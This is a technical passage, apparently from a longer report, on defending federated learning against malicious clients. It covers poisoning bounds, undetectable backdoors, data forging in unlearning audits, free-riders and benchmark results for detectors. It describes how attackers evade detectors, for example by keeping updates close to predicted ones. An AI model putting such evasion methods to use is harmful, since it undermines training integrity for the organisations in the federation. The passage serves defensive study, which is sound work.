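Suppose all ten hospitals have their lowest loss at $x = 1$, but the tenth's loss is ten times as steep. With a learning rate of 1, the nine send updates of 1 and the tenth sends 10 when $x = 0$. At $x = 0.9$ they send 0.1 and 1, and at $x = 0.99$ they send 0.01 and 0.1. The tenth hospital's update is always ten times as large as the others, but the gap between them shrinks towards 0. A malicious client that keeps sending 10 therefore becomes easier to spot. If it shrinks its updates to match the honest ones, it has less and less influence.

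Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the honest optimum under this condition. They expect large neural networks to meet it because such networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough parameters to fit the training data. When the researchers widened the layers of their MNIST network, the measured $B^2$ fell, and the training loss decreased faster even with malicious clients present.

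The proof covers only mild differences between clients. It requires

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

where $c$ is a constant that describes the quality of the aggregation rule. With 10% malicious clients and $c = 1$, $B^2$ has to be below 0.17. In the ten-hospital example it is about 2. The limit of $1/(2+B^2)$ would allow values up to 8 for the same malicious share, so the proof's condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

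Even a large model can't fit every client if their data contradict one another. If two hospitals diagnose the same scan differently because they follow different guidelines, one model can't agree with both, however many parameters it has. Language data can conflict in the same way. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of users who would complete "vaccines are" differently, and contrasts this with ordinary image classification, where most people would choose the same label. Such disagreement makes a malicious user harder to distinguish from a genuine one, and more text from each user would not remove it.

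In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement between honest clients that more data can remove from disagreement that it can't. In their regression model, each honest client has its own true relationship between inputs and outputs, and draws $\tau$ new examples in every round. Differences caused by having few examples shrink in proportion to $1/\tau$, and so does the paper's equivalent of $B^2$. With enough data, a suitable rule can therefore tolerate any share of malicious clients below one half. Differences between the clients' true relationships leave an error proportional to $\kappa$, however much data the clients collect. If the true relationships are the same, that error is 0.

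This result depends on two assumptions that many federations would not meet. Clients need new examples every round, whereas a hospital usually trains on the same records repeatedly. For linear regression, Toso and colleagues also assume that every honest client's inputs vary equally in all directions. This excludes the case that lowered the limit to $1/(2+B^2)$, in which most hospitals have no data about a disease.

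A model that could fit all the data may still not do so during training. Small networks can fit MNIST well, yet Ruan and colleagues still found a gap between robust rules and averaging. Federations that stop early or train only a small adapter may end with more disagreement.

The exception also doesn't rule out backdoors, because it only guarantees a low loss on honest clients' data, which may not include the inputs a backdoor affects. A large model can learn the honest examples and a backdoor together, since the two don't contradict each other. The updates of a client with backdoored data would then shrink along with everyone else's. Karimireddy and colleagues limit their claims to overall accuracy and describe backdoors as an open problem.

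### When plain averaging is the better choice

The worst cases so far assume that a malicious client can send any update. A client that only mislabels its data is more limited, and the server may do better against it without a robust rule.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study clients that run the prescribed training faithfully on data with any number of wrong labels. They assume that a poisoned client's gradient is never further than some distance $A$ from the honest average. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the plain average is $(1-\delta)$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the poisoned one. Its error is therefore

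$$\delta\,\lVert \text{poisoned average} - \text{honest average} \rVert \;\le\; \delta A$$

The guarantee for a robust rule depends instead on $\xi$, the greatest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. When clients differ a lot, a robust rule can harm the model more by discarding or shrinking honest updates than it helps by limiting poisoned ones.

Peng and colleagues proved that no algorithm that treats clients alike can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$. Averaging achieves the order of $\delta^2 A^2$, so if $A$ is no larger than the order of $\xi$, no algorithm of this kind can improve on averaging by more than a constant factor. For the trimmed mean, the corresponding guarantee is worse by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, ignoring constants. This factor is 1.6 when 10% of clients are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

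This all assumes that $A$ is bounded, which is reasonable for mislabelled data. For example, the last-layer bias gradients that reveal a client's labels lie between −1 and 1 whatever the labels are. Peng and colleagues proved a similar limit for the full gradient of softmax regression, a one-layer classifier, and the distances they measured in small neural networks were also bounded. A client that can replace its inputs as well as its labels, or make up its update, isn't subject to this limit. If the tenth hospital sends a million instead of 10, the average moves by about 100,000.

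Their experiments compared averaging with four defences, using ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. When each client held a single class, averaging was the most accurate method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it was less accurate than training without poisoning. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because the poisoned client held all the training images of its class. When the data were evenly mixed, averaging lost its advantage, and in softmax regression it was clearly the worst method. To choose averaging on this basis, a server's operator needs to know that the clients' data differ a lot and that malicious clients will do no more than mislabel their data.

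### Limiting damage and identifying culprits

In the ten-hospital example, a server that outputs 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the right answer. The server can choose this output without determining whether the tenth hospital is malicious, and doing so gives it no new information about that hospital.

Identifying the culprit is harder. Any test the server runs on the messages flags the tenth hospital with the same probability, $p$, in both situations. The chance of falsely accusing an honest hospital is therefore $p$, and the chance of missing a malicious one is $1 - p$. These add up to 1, so a test that catches 90% of malicious clients in this position also accuses 90% of the honest ones. If malicious clients send such an update as often as honest ones do, receiving it shouldn't change the server's estimate of the probability that the client is malicious, so an estimate of 1% should stay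 at 1%.

A malicious update is hard to recognise when it falls within the range of honest ones, and that range is wider when clients differ more. Many other bad updates are easier to recognise. If honest clients are nearly alike, a client has to stand out to do much damage, and garbled or enormous updates can stand out even when the data are uneven.

Inspecting the model's parameters more closely does not solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains certain models built on random features can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the parameters can detect. The proof assumes that a cryptographic problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve.

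The guarantees for robust rules concern only how far the combined update is from the honest average. They don't imply that the clients a rule leaves out are malicious. In the MNIST test without attackers, Krum used one client's update in each step and discarded all the others, even though every client was honest.

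## Does an update show which data produced it, or that any training took place?

A linear regression predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. If the loss on one example is $(w \cdot x - y)^2/2$, its gradient is the prediction error times the input, $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. Suppose the shared model is $w = (1, 1)$ and the learning rate is 1. Client C's update from the toy round, (−3, 4), could then have any of these origins:

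| What C did | Prediction | Error | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one step on $x = (3, -4)$, $y = -2$ | −1 | 1 | (−3, 4) |
| Took one step on $x = (6, -8)$, $y = -2.5$ | −2 | 0.5 | (−3, 4) |
| Typed in two numbers | none | none | (−3, 4) |

The server receives the same message in all three cases, so it cannot tell them apart by any test on the message. The second example has twice the input and half the error, so their product is the same. For any non-zero number $a$, the input $a(3, -4)$ with $y = -(a + 1/a)$ gives the same update.

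Adding a bias to the model removes this ambiguity. The gradient for the bias is the prediction error itself, so with a bias of 0 the two examples give the updates (−3, 4, −1) and (−3, 4, −0.5). The server can divide the first two numbers by the third, as in gradient inversion, and get (3, −4) from one update and (6, −8) from the other. But C could also send three made-up numbers. In this model, any three numbers are the update of exactly one example, provided the last number isn't 0. The server can therefore work out which example C must have used if C trained as prescribed, but not whether C did.

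With larger models, the server can detect some fabricated updates. In one FedSGD step, each example adds a rank-one matrix to a linear layer's weight gradient, so ten examples can't produce a rank above ten. If a client claims ten examples but fills a 100-by-100 layer with random numbers, the rank will almost certainly be 100, and the server can reject the update. Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a client can pass with an update computed on ten invented examples.

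### Correct training on invented data

Suppose the server could verify that C ran the training program exactly. C could no longer make up its update directly, but it could still choose the example it trains on. If C changes the label of (3, −4) from −2 to −11, the prediction error becomes 10 and correct training produces the update (−30, 40). In this regression, every vector is the correct update for some example, so checking only the calculation does not limit what C can send.

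Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove a result of this kind for a whole training run. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a model $\theta_n$ of their own as well as the shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n)$$

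where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a user's model fits their data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and $\mathcal{R}$ penalises the distance between that model and the shared one. Each user sends the server the gradient of their own penalty with respect to $\rho$.

The theorem compares a user who can send false gradients with one who can only choose false data. If false gradients can bring the shared model to some target, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a dataset on which correct training brings the model within $\varepsilon$ of that target. The converse also holds.

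The result assumes that the losses are convex, the learning rate is constant, and the false gradients converge to a fixed value. The training method must also have a property that the paper calls local PAC* learning, which means that a user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a personal model as close as they like to the one their data describe, whatever the other users send. Honest users would have little reason to take part without this property, but it applies equally to a user whose data describe a false model, and the proof relies on that.

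Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that personalised linear and logistic regression have this property. Deep networks generally lack it because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing what it computes, so the data don't determine a unique set of parameters. The theory does essentially apply to a network whose layers are all frozen except the last, but turning false gradients into data then requires finding inputs that produce any chosen internal representation. The theorem also concerns where training ends up, so it doesn't imply that every individual false gradient has a matching dataset.

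Within this scope, checking that clients train correctly does not remove the threat from malicious ones. A data poisoner could hand over its whole dataset, prove every step of the calculation and claim that the data reflect its honest opinion. The equivalence also means that earlier limits on robust learning apply to data poisoning. With $F$ malicious users among $N$, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average is less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. For one malicious user in ten, the limit is a ninth of that largest distance, even if all ten users train exactly as instructed.

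### Can an auditor check which data a model came from?

A server might ask the client to show its data to the server or to an auditor. Researchers who study data forging (claiming that a model came from data other than its real training set) have debated how much this would prove. The debate began outside federated learning, with requests to delete personal data.

Suppose someone asks a company to remove their record from a model. The company replies that it trained without the record, and offers a log containing every intermediate model and the batch used at each step. An auditor recomputes the steps and accepts the log if

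$$\lVert w_{i+1} - g(w_i, B_i) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

at every step, where $g(w_i, B_i)$ is the result of training model $w_i$ on batch $B_i$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding differences between computers.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, say that one dataset forges another if its batches can replace the originals without changing any of the logged models, and the log still passes verification. If the replacement dataset lacks the deleted record, the same models could have been trained with or without it. The researchers conclude that neither the final model nor the log can prove deletion, and that an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced them.

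Their argument that forgeries exist relies on averaging. The average gradients of large batches from the same population all lie near the population's average, so they also lie near one another. Thudi and colleagues prove that a dataset of $n$ batches, each with $b$ examples, forges another dataset from the same population with tolerance $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$\left[\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(1 - \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)^{n}\right)\right]^{m\alpha}$$

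Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of a one-example update, $m$ is the maximum number of steps in a log and $\alpha$ is the number of possible logs. The probability approaches 1 as the batch size $b$ grows, but if $\sigma^2$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001, the formula gives no useful guarantee until $b$ exceeds 100 million, far more than the number of images in MNIST.

Much smaller batches were enough in their experiments. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST and searched the remaining images for batches that could replace those containing a deleted image. With batches of 1,000, the error was about $10^{-6}$. When they restricted the search to 1,000 images, it was still below $10^{-4}$. They warned that a stricter check might catch these forgeries.

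### How strict can the auditor be?

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ. Graphics processors (GPUs) often choose the fastest available routine while a program runs, and different routines add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Even with this tuning turned off, different GPUs gave different results. The table shows how large the differences were for LeNet on MNIST with batches of 100.

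| Honest recomputation | Same GPU model | Different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Tuning off | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

An auditor with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would reject forgeries with an error of $10^{-6}$, the size Thudi and colleagues reported, but would also reject honest work done on a different GPU. Raising the tolerance to $10^{-6}$ would allow the honest work to pass but might allow the forgeries to pass too.

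Suliman and colleagues also ran the published forging methods on tables, images and text. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference, and still about 100 times with bfloat16, a less precise number format.

Replacing one example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes about as large as the honest error. In other tests, it was from ten to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forging worked best on examples the model already fitted well, since their small gradients contribute little to the average.

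Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed auditor can detect the existing methods, though choosing how much error to tolerate is difficult. They report that Baluta and colleagues take a stricter position and would accept no error if the auditor has the original hardware, software and random seeds. The disagreement is partly about which of these an auditor can expect to have. A hospital might keep its training computer for an inspection, but an auditor of a federation of phones can't assume matching hardware.

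### How rare are matching datasets?

The published methods search among existing training examples. A forger could also construct new ones, and the mathematics of doing so helps explain why gradient inversion works. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network with biases and ordinary class labels, two different examples never have exactly the same gradient. Batches are different. If each example has $d$ input values, the batch has $b$ examples and the first hidden layer has $d_1$ neurons, infinitely many other batches give the same gradient whenever

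$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

For MNIST's 784-pixel images and a first layer of 100 neurons, this holds from 115 images upwards.

The researchers constructed a batch of this kind for 32 images and a network with eight hidden neurons, and its gradient matched to within about $10^{-7}$. However, the altered images may contain pixel values that no real image can have. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a matching batch of valid images, and conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. A server that inverts a gradient also excludes these impossible images when it searches for natural-looking ones. If the client is honest, the remaining candidates may be very close to its real data.

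Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare matching examples are. They define the forging set of an example as all the data points whose gradients lie within $\varepsilon$ of its own. For linear regression without a bias, they consider inputs no longer than $R$ and labels between $-R$ and $R$. The share of that space in the forging set is at most

$$\frac{d}{d-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{R^2}$$

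In C's regression, $d$ is 2. With $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at most 0.02% of the possible examples produce a gradient within $\varepsilon$ of C's, and the sharper bound for small tolerances reduces this to less than one in a million. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the forging set consists only of the curves given by $a(3, -4)$ and $-(a + 1/a)$, which have no volume.

For more general smooth models, the volume shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$ as the tolerance falls, where $r$ is the largest number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. The constant factor can grow very quickly with $d$, so the bound may be uninformative for large images unless the tolerance is extremely small.

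Although chance matches are rare, someone can still solve for a match, as the example with (6, −8) shows. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the forged data would look unusual, so an auditor could detect the forgery by testing whether the batches resemble the expected population. This seems reasonable for a company that has to show its batches, but a federated learning server never sees its clients' batches.

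A dishonest client also has an easier task than a forger, who has to match an existing gradient with different data. The client can choose its data first and send whatever update results. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a proof of correct training does not rule out forgery if the trainer can choose its own batches.

### Clients that do no training

Some clients may want the shared model without doing the training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists a lack of data, privacy concerns and limited computing power among the reasons. Such clients are called free-riders. Lin, Du and Liu introduced the term to the field in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019), which considered clients that have no data and make up updates to collect a reward. Nakamura adds that an organisation may train honestly at first and stop later, when its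 budget or priorities change. Current federations often rely on contracts, which can require training but can't show that it happened.

The simplest free-rider returns the shared model unchanged, so its update is zero. If C does this in the toy round while claiming 200 examples, the average becomes

$$\tfrac14(3,4) + \tfrac14(4,3) + \tfrac12(0,0) = (1.75,\ 1.75)$$

Without C, it would be (3.5, 3.5), so C makes the model move only half as far, though in the same direction. The model still stops moving when A's and B's updates cancel.

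In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) analyse FedAvg when some clients are free-riders, which send updates without training. Using a simplified model of local training, they prove that the shared model still converges, on average, to the one the honest clients would have trained alone. The final model varies more when the free-riders claim to have more training examples. They also found that free-riders can disguise their updates with suitable random noise without preventing convergence. A good final model is therefore not evidence that every client contributed.

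Fraboni and colleagues note that a server can easily spot a client that returns the model unchanged, that is, sends a zero update. An honest client could in principle do this too. If C's only example is $x = (3, -4)$ with $y = -1$, the model already predicts it perfectly and the correct update is (0, 0). In a network with millions of parameters, an exact zero in every entry would be strong evidence of free-riding. A small update would not be, because honest clients' updates also shrink as the model improves.

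Free-riders are harder to detect when they imitate the shared model's recent changes. Suppose the server weights clients equally, so the toy round changes the model by (1.33, 3.67). In the next round, A, B and C send the same updates again, and a fourth client does no training and sends (1.33, 3.67). The fourth client's update has cosine similarities of about 0.96, 0.84 and 0.55 with those from A, B and C. C's update has similarities of only 0.28 and 0 with those from A and B, so a server that flags updates with unusual directions would flag C before the free-rider.

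Nakamura's detector, S2-WEF, looks for this imitation. Each client reports a table showing how often each weight in the network's second-to-last layer changed by more than the average amount during local training. The server simulates the table that a client would report if it merely copied the model's last change. It then gives each client two scores, one for how closely its table matches the simulated one and one for how far it differs from the other clients' tables. To reduce false accusations, the server accuses clients only if it finds a distinct suspicious group and at least half the group's members exceed the threshold for one of the scores.

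Nakamura tested ten clients, one of which stopped training after two rounds. The tests covered four datasets, even and uneven data, and five kinds of free-riding. S2-WEF's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings, where 1 means that a detector finds every free-rider and flags no other client. Lin and colleagues' detector, which has to learn in advance what honest updates look like, scored close to zero against some of the imitators. Nakamura suggests that the clients' data during the test may have differed too much from the data used when the detector was learning.

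These results are encouraging for a small group of organisations, but the server must also take the clients' tables on trust. The free-riders in the tests fabricated their tables, but only in the ways Nakamura chose. Uneven data caused trouble here too. The lowest average, 0.861, came mainly from one run on income data in which an honest client's table happened to resemble the simulated one.

A client may also train on very little data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a free-rider that duplicates a very small dataset until it is as large as the average client's. Any method that tracks only the amount of data would miss this. The paper instead estimates each client's contribution from its update and flags outliers. With one free-rider among five clients, detection was weaker early in training, and the method sometimes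 flagged the wrong client.

A server can also look for traces of data in the update. *FRIDA* (2024) proposes using privacy attacks to detect free-riders. If an attack designed to expose a client's data finds nothing, the client may not have used any. But large batches and many local steps can also hide an honest client's data, and a client that trains on public photographs or invented records can leave convincing traces.

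## How well do detectors based on updates alone perform in experiments?

A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious clients it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest clients it flags. Most published tests report the accuracy of the final model instead of these rates. For attacks with a particular target, they also report the attack success rate, which is how often the model makes the mistake the attacker wanted. These figures show how well the model performs despite the attack, but not whether the server identified the right clients.

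### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FLPoison, to compare defences under the same conditions. It runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training schemes and with even or uneven data, for a total of 2,040 settings. One scheme is FedSGD and the other is, in effect, FedAvg with equal weights. For the uneven data, they drew the mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a common method in which a smaller parameter makes the data more uneven.

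Eight of the attacks falsify the update to lower the model's overall accuracy. The other seven use corrupted training data to cause a particular mistake. The table shows average MNIST results, in per cent, for plain averaging and five of the defences, with the two training schemes combined.

| Rule | Accuracy, falsified updates, even data | The same, uneven data | Attack success, corrupted data, even data | The same, uneven data |
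|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73 | 52 | 84 | 69 |
| Krum | 71 | 46 | 16 | 42 |
| Median | 89 | 56 | 40 | 45 |
| DnC | 96 | 70 | 49 | 58 |
| FLAME | 90 | 63 | 9 | 35 |
| FLTrust | 94 | 90 | 21 | 17 |

Among the defences that rely on updates alone, DnC kept the highest average accuracy against falsified updates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the clients that lie farthest along it. FLTrust is the only defence in the table that was nearly unaffected by uneven data, but its server also uses a small clean dataset. Six of the 17 defences, including Krum and the trimmed mean, did worse on MNIST than plain averaging.

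Averaged over both datasets, every defence did worse against falsified updates when the data were uneven. The Min-Max attack, for example, keeps a malicious update no farther from any honest update than honest updates are from one another, so the malicious update can deviate further when honest clients differ more. Under FedSGD on MNIST, average accuracy across the defences was 87.2% with even data and 27.6% with uneven data. On CIFAR-10 it fell less, from 67.1% to 49.9%, and some of that drop came from the uneven data itself, which lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points even without an attack.

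The ranking of defences changes when the attacker corrupts data. Krum did badly against falsified updates but was among the best at blocking targeted attacks, only 9% of which succeeded against it on CIFAR-10. However, its accuracy under these attacks was 44.6% with uneven CIFAR-10 data and FedSGD, about ten points below plain averaging. FLTrust, the strongest defence in another test, allowed 46% of targeted attacks to succeed on CIFAR-10, compared with 19% on MNIST.

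A server that monitors only accuracy could miss these attacks. With plain averaging on MNIST, the model was still 89.6% accurate while the attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time.

FLPoison's labels don't cleanly separate data poisoning from model poisoning. Only two of the seven attacks it classes as data poisoning leave the prescribed training unchanged, while the other five also change the training or the resulting update. The data poisoning and model poisoning attacks also have different goals, so a difference in results between them may reflect the attacker's goal more than where the falsification took place.

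### What easy tests conceal

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that many tested them under conditions that make a defence look strong. About 30% used only MNIST, about 40% tried simple attacks such as random noise or swapped labels, and about half used evenly mixed data. Only 24% tested a cross-device federation, and 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

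They then re-tested three defences, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. The first was the trimmed mean, tested against an attack designed for it. With FedAvg, the attack reduced accuracy by at most about two points on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

Uneven data made the trimmed mean much weaker against attacks, which tests without an attacker would not show. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the data more uneven, reduced accuracy only from 88% to 86% without an attack. Under attack, the same change reduced accuracy from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%. FLPoison uses 0.5, so its results may be too optimistic for federations with more uneven data.

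Results also depend on how an experiment makes the data uneven. Another popular method gives clients datasets of nearly equal size and creates groups of clients with similar data. At this method's most uneven setting, the trimmed mean still reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% under the same attack with the Dirichlet method.

The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's update from earlier rounds and flags the group whose updates fit the predictions worst. On slightly noisy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it made no mistakes. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is a different writer, it flagged no clients and so missed every malicious one.

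Khan and colleagues also evaluated FLDetector against an attacker that knew the detector's test and kept its updates close to what the server would predict. With FedSGD on MNIST and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector flagged 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it flagged 62% of the honest clients and 70% of the malicious ones.

The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack and relies on a detector to identify which clients to leave out. It raised accuracy on MNIST from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% reached without an attack, but on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it ended 11 and 19 points below the accuracy reached without an attack. These tests assumed perfect detection. In another test, the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and removed 30% of honest ones, and FedRecover reached only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. In one comparison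 with the same number of client updates, training from scratch worked better than repair, reaching about 80% while FedRecover reached about 76%.

Khan and colleagues recommend testing defences with strong attacks tailored to them, and regard simple attacks as weak. The FLPoison results are a reason to test with simple attacks too, because a defence that handles sophisticated attacks may still fail against a crude one. On CIFAR-10, random noise and reversed updates lowered average accuracy to 50.3% and 54.2%, about as low as the 50.5% for an attack optimised to get past Krum.

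### Four recent detectors

GShield, EnCAgg, PoCQ and STAR-FL appeared between December 2025 and August 2026. The results below all come from their own designers.

PoCQ has the most informative tests, because they include detection and false-alarm rates. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, designed it for federations without a central server, where committees of four to six clients judge each update, but a server could run the same test:

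1. For each of the model's four weight matrices, the judge computes the norm of the change and divides it by the median for the other updates it holds.
2. It rejects the update if two or more of these ratios are above 2.5 or below 0.1.
3. It also rejects the update if its cosine similarity with the median direction is below −0.1.

The test reduces an update of about 1.66 million numbers to five. The experiment used images of colon tissue and 20 clients, four of them malicious. For the uneven data, the split among clients again followed a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. The table labels each attack by what it leaves looking normal and gives the percentage of updates excluded.

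| What looks normal | Malicious, uneven data | Honest, uneven data | Malicious, even data | Honest, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average direction (random noise) | 93.0 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Every norm (reversed update) | 91.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 0.0 |
| Result under an assumed defence | 7.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 0.3 |
| Distance from honest updates | 5.0 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Value of each parameter | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

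PoCQ caught most of the crude attacks and very few of the others. The attackers in the last three rows saw every honest update, which the committee system would normally prevent, so those figures understate PoCQ's own performance but are still a useful warning for other systems. In the last row, malicious updates had an average cosine of 0.692 with the reference direction, compared with 0.226 for honest ones, so raising the minimum cosine would have removed honest updates first.

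The missed attacks did limited damage in this test. With uneven data, they reduced the accuracy of plain, undefended averaging by at most about two points. Abed and colleagues similarly argue that noise weak enough to pass PoCQ does little harm. PoCQ caught 93% of noisy updates at one strength and only 13% at half that strength. However, PoCQ's accuracy with the weakest noise was 74.65%, about three points lower than without an attack. Either weak noise does some harm, or accuracy varies by a few points between runs.

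PoCQ also depends on most clients being honest when the attackers act alike. When eight of the 20 clients sent reversed updates, accuracy was 77.6%. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2% and PoCQ rejected 96% of honest updates. Random noise did much less harm, even when 11 of the 20 clients sent it, because the noisy updates pointed in different directions.

GShield learns what honest updates look like during "safe rounds", which are assumed to be free of attacks. Sameera and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. The malicious clients swapped labels, did not know the defence, and began attacking only after the safe rounds, so the experiment's design guaranteed the method's main assumption.

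With five safe rounds and 25% of clients malicious, the final model trained with GShield recognised 76.8% of the attacked class in one network-traffic dataset. With Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME, it recognised less than 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, GShield's lead over the best alternative was only 3.5 points, and it shrank to 0.3 with 15 safe rounds. The researchers evaluated the final model rather than the individual accusations, so the results don't show how many honest clients GShield excluded.

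*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs at least two clients the server knows to be honest. The server reduces each update to a point in the plane, using the two directions in which the updates vary most. It groups nearby points, judging nearness by the distance between two known honest clients, and keeps the group that contains those clients or lies closest to them. A small generator then adds artificial points around the edge of that group to reconnect honest clients just outside it. The server gives equal weight to the updates it keeps.

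With 20 clients, 60% of them malicious, EnCAgg kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 80% against three attacks. The seven alternatives ended at about 20% or lower, except FLTrust against one of the attacks. EnCAgg uses clients known to be honest to identify which group to trust, even when most clients are malicious. Most of the alternatives had no such help, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. It would have been useful to also compare EnCAgg with training on the known honest clients alone.

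The attackers in those tests did not know the aggregation rule. In a separate test, attackers knew the rule and kept their points in the plane close to the honest ones. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.51% when 10% of clients were malicious and 94.67% when 60% were. The best alternative reached 76.08% at 60%. Much of EnCAgg's benefit seems to come from its simpler parts. On a news recommendation task, removing the generator lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, and going back to full-size updates lowered it by about 0.7.

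Tabassum and Wu tested STAR-FL against backdoor attacks with 20 clients, half of which took part in each round. They report lower attack success rates than with earlier defences. They assume that attackers know their own data but nothing about the aggregation rule, though they also test one attack they call adaptive.

The STAR-FL paper gives two conflicting rules for removing updates, and they could exclude very different numbers of honest clients. In the text, the server removes an update if both the similarity test and the history test flag it. In the pseudocode, it removes an update if either test does. The similarity test always flags one of its two clusters, so the pseudocode version would exclude clients in every round.

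A later step can also penalise ordinary disagreement among clients. For each parameter, the server counts how many of the remaining clients' updates would raise it and subtracts the number that would lower it. If the difference is no larger than a threshold of 3 or 4, the server reverses the combined change. Suppose the threshold is 4, seven clients raise a parameter by 1, and three lower it by 1. With equal weights, the average change is an increase of 0.4, but the difference of 4 does not exceed the threshold, so the server lowers the parameter by 0.4.

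Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the attack has the same name. The LIE attack keeps each parameter within the usual spread of honest values. In the EnCAgg tests, LIE with 10% of clients malicious reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 82.03% to 37.07%. In FLPoison, with even data and FedSGD, average accuracy across the defences was 74.4% under LIE, compared with 74.7% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the standard formula, which set the attack's strength low. A defence can therefore look effective because its testers used a mild version of the attack.

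None of these tests involved fine-tuning a large language model. Khan and colleagues trained a small next-word model, EnCAgg's news recommender also processes text, and the other experiments used images or network records. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors would work in a federation that shares adapters for a large model, such as the cancer centres working with MedGemma.

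### Nine malicious clients and fifty honest ones

If few clients are malicious, most of the clients a detector flags can be honest, even when its error rates are low. Suppose 10 of a federation's 1,000 clients are malicious, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it flags 0.9 × 10 = 9 malicious clients and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged clients are malicious.

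In general, if a share $\pi$ of clients is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

In many experiments, 20% of clients are malicious. The same detector would then flag 180 malicious clients and 40 honest ones, so 82% of the flagged clients would be malicious. With only ten malicious clients, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% or lower for at least half of the flagged clients to be malicious.

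PoCQ's false-alarm rate was usually below that. If its rates for uneven data carried over to 1,000 clients, it would flag about nine malicious clients and three honest ones when the attackers sent random noise. Against the attack that keeps distances normal, it would flag an average of 0.5 malicious clients and about seven honest ones.

False alarms also build up over time. If honest clients took part in every round and each had an independent 5% chance of being flagged each time, a server that permanently banned clients the first time they were flagged would lose 92% of the honest ones within 50 rounds. PoCQ instead lowers a client's reputation after a rejection and suspends the client temporarily if its reputation falls too far. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and each further one is twice as long. Across tests of five attacks with uneven data, PoCQ suspended eight of 20 malicious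 clients and four of 80 honest ones.

False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across clients, because a client with unusual data stands out every time. Suppose only 40 of the 990 honest clients have examples of a particular dialect. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could remove all 40 and still keep about 95% of honest clients. The final model would then be trained without any examples of the dialect, but its average accuracy might hardly change.

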